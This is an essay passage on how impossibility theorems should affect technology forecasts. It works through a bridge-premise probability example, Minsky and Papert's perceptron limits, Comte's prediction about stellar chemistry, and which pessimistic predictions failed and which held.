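The theorem alone leaves the forecast where it was. It can change the forecast only through a bridge premise, such as "technology can keep improving only if someone finds a general solution to the halting problem". If that premise is true, the theorem makes levelling off certain. If it is false, the theorem is irrelevant and the chance stays at 20 per cent. For a forecaster who gives the premise a probability of b, the new chance of levelling off is b + (1 − b) × 0.20:

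| Bridge premise | Probability of the premise | Chance of levelling off before the theorem | Chance after the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 20% | 21.6% |
| Strong | 60% | 20% | 68% |

The theorem is equally certain in both rows, so anyone defending the forecast needs evidence for the premise, such as a record of important technologies that stopped improving because engineers could not settle undecidable questions. The technologies that have come close to a ceiling, including single-junction solar cells and error-correcting codes for noisy channels, did so for other reasons.

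A theorem can also change the forecast of someone who had doubted that provable limits exist. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that ingenuity can overcome every obstacle. If it can, she gives technology no chance of levelling off, and if it cannot, a 40 per cent chance, so her overall estimate is 20 per cent. Turing's theorem shows that ingenuity cannot overcome every obstacle, which raises her estimate to 40 per cent.

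This happens only once. Mathematicians have known the theorem for ninety years, and a forecaster who already considered it in reaching 20 per cent should not count it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for analogies in general, since they usually rearrange what people already know. One solution is to let an analogy influence how seriously people take a new hypothesis before they test it.

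### Minsky and Papert on perceptrons

Two AI researchers proved a limit for one kind of machine, the perceptron, and then guessed that the limit would extend to other kinds. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s to recognise patterns. It runs many small tests on a picture, multiplies each result by a weight, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights.

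*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) proves that a perceptron whose tests each cover only a small patch of the picture cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece, whatever weights it uses. The proof compares four long figures. We can picture each as three long horizontal bars, with a short link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is. If one goes up and the other down, the figure is in one piece.

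Suppose both links are up, and the perceptron correctly answers no because its total is 1 below the threshold. Moving only the left link down joins the figure into one piece, so it must raise the total by more than 1. The same is true of moving only the right link down. No test covers both ends, so moving both links down raises the total by the sum of the two amounts, to more than 1 above the threshold. The perceptron then answers yes, even though the top bar is now separate.

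Larger tests can avoid the problem, but on a grid of 100 by 100 points with opposite edges joined, some tests would each have to cover many hundreds of points. The same argument shows that a perceptron whose tests each use one input cannot compute whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different.

The theorems cover machines with a single layer of weighted votes. Minsky and Papert also considered networks with several layers, and asked researchers to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" (quoted in Quotewise). O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That is a little harsh, since they presented it as a judgment and allowed that someone might discover a powerful new theorem about learning. But they kept to it in the expanded edition of 1988, where they conjectured that the training methods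 then available would not work very well on large networks, except for problems that were simple in a certain sense.

By then a network with an extra layer had learned to tell whether two inputs differ, though it needed 2,232 rounds of training. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, writes that one can be impressed either that the machine learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He also writes that people had read the 1969 book as proof that neural networks had no future, when it had shown "something much less". More than half of it was about what perceptrons can do.

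Large networks with many layers now run chatbots and predict protein structures. The theorems about perceptrons are still true, but the conjecture about deeper networks was false. The analogy fails Bartha's test because the proof depends on every local test feeding directly into the final vote. In a deeper network, a middle layer can first combine information from both ends of the figure.

Minsky and Papert also reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, and that the machines usually did well on very simple problems but much worse on harder ones. This was good evidence about the machines of the 1960s, but it could not show what people would do with better training methods and far more computing power.

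### Comte on the stars

The French philosopher Auguste Comte had no theorem when he wrote in 1835 that people could never study the chemical composition of the stars. According to AIP's *Comte's Bad Prediction*, he reasoned that astronomers can investigate only what "simple visual observations" reveal. They could hope to learn the stars' sizes and movements this way, but chemists at the time identified a substance by handling a sample.

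Comte was right that nobody could fetch a sample from a star, but he wrongly assumed that starlight contains no chemical information. Hearnshaw (2010), in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*, points out that there were already clues that it did. Joseph Fraunhofer had spread sunlight into its colours and found dark lines at particular places. By 1823 he had also shown that Sirius and Betelgeuse have different lines, though they share some.

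In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff matched two of the Sun's dark lines to the bright lines that sodium produces in a flame, and concluded that the Sun contains sodium. He soon added iron, calcium and other metals. In 1864 William Huggins and William Miller reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, but only five of these, including hydrogen and iron, were correct.

Measuring how much of each element a star contains took much longer, because astronomers first needed to know how atoms absorb light at different temperatures and pressures. In 1925 Cecilia Payne estimated the amounts of 18 elements and found that hydrogen and helium far outweigh the rest, a result so unexpected that she doubted it. Reliable measurements came about a century after Comte's prediction.

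Comte would have been right if he had written "not for twenty years" instead of "never". His "never" depended on a premise about light that he had not tested.

### The pessimists who were right

Stories like Comte's are popular, and Brady's prediction that nobody would ever prove the fifth busy beaver value is another example. *Overconfident Pessimism* collects several more. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The essay argues that scientists who consider the future hard to predict should not be confident that a technology is at least fifty years away.

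One reader asked how anyone can call the pessimists overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. Suppose scientists make 100 predictions that something will never happen, and 90 of them hold. Those 90 make dull stories, so a collection of famous predictions may contain only the 10 that failed. Someone who reads the collection could conclude that such predictions always fail, although most of them held.

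Yudkowsky (2013), in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, distinguishes scientists who invented reasons for pessimism from those who reasoned well and were still wrong. He puts Lord Kelvin in the second group. Kelvin calculated that the Sun was only tens of millions of years old because he did not know about nuclear energy. A reader added graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that such flat crystals could not be stable, but their argument applied to crystals of essentially infinite size, and in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated a finite one.

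Perpetual motion is the best-known case in which the pessimists were right. Inventors have often proposed a wheel with weights on hinged arms. The arms swing outwards on one side, which seems to make that side heavier and keep the wheel turning. But after a full turn every weight is back at its starting height, so gravity has added no net energy, while friction has removed some. The wheel therefore slows down and stops.

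The same reasoning covers designs nobody has thought of yet, because energy is conserved in all of them. Readers of *Overconfident Pessimism* also mention squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible. The case against perpetual motion rests on physical laws rather than a mathematical proof, but those laws have held in every test so far.

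The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for squaring the circle and for perpetual motion machines in 1775. This was more than a century before Lindemann proved that the circle cannot be squared, and decades before physicists formulated the conservation of energy. The academicians relied only on a long record of failures and a general understanding of mechanics, and nobody has since proved them wrong. The US patent office does not normally ask inventors for a working model, but it does for perpetual motion machines.
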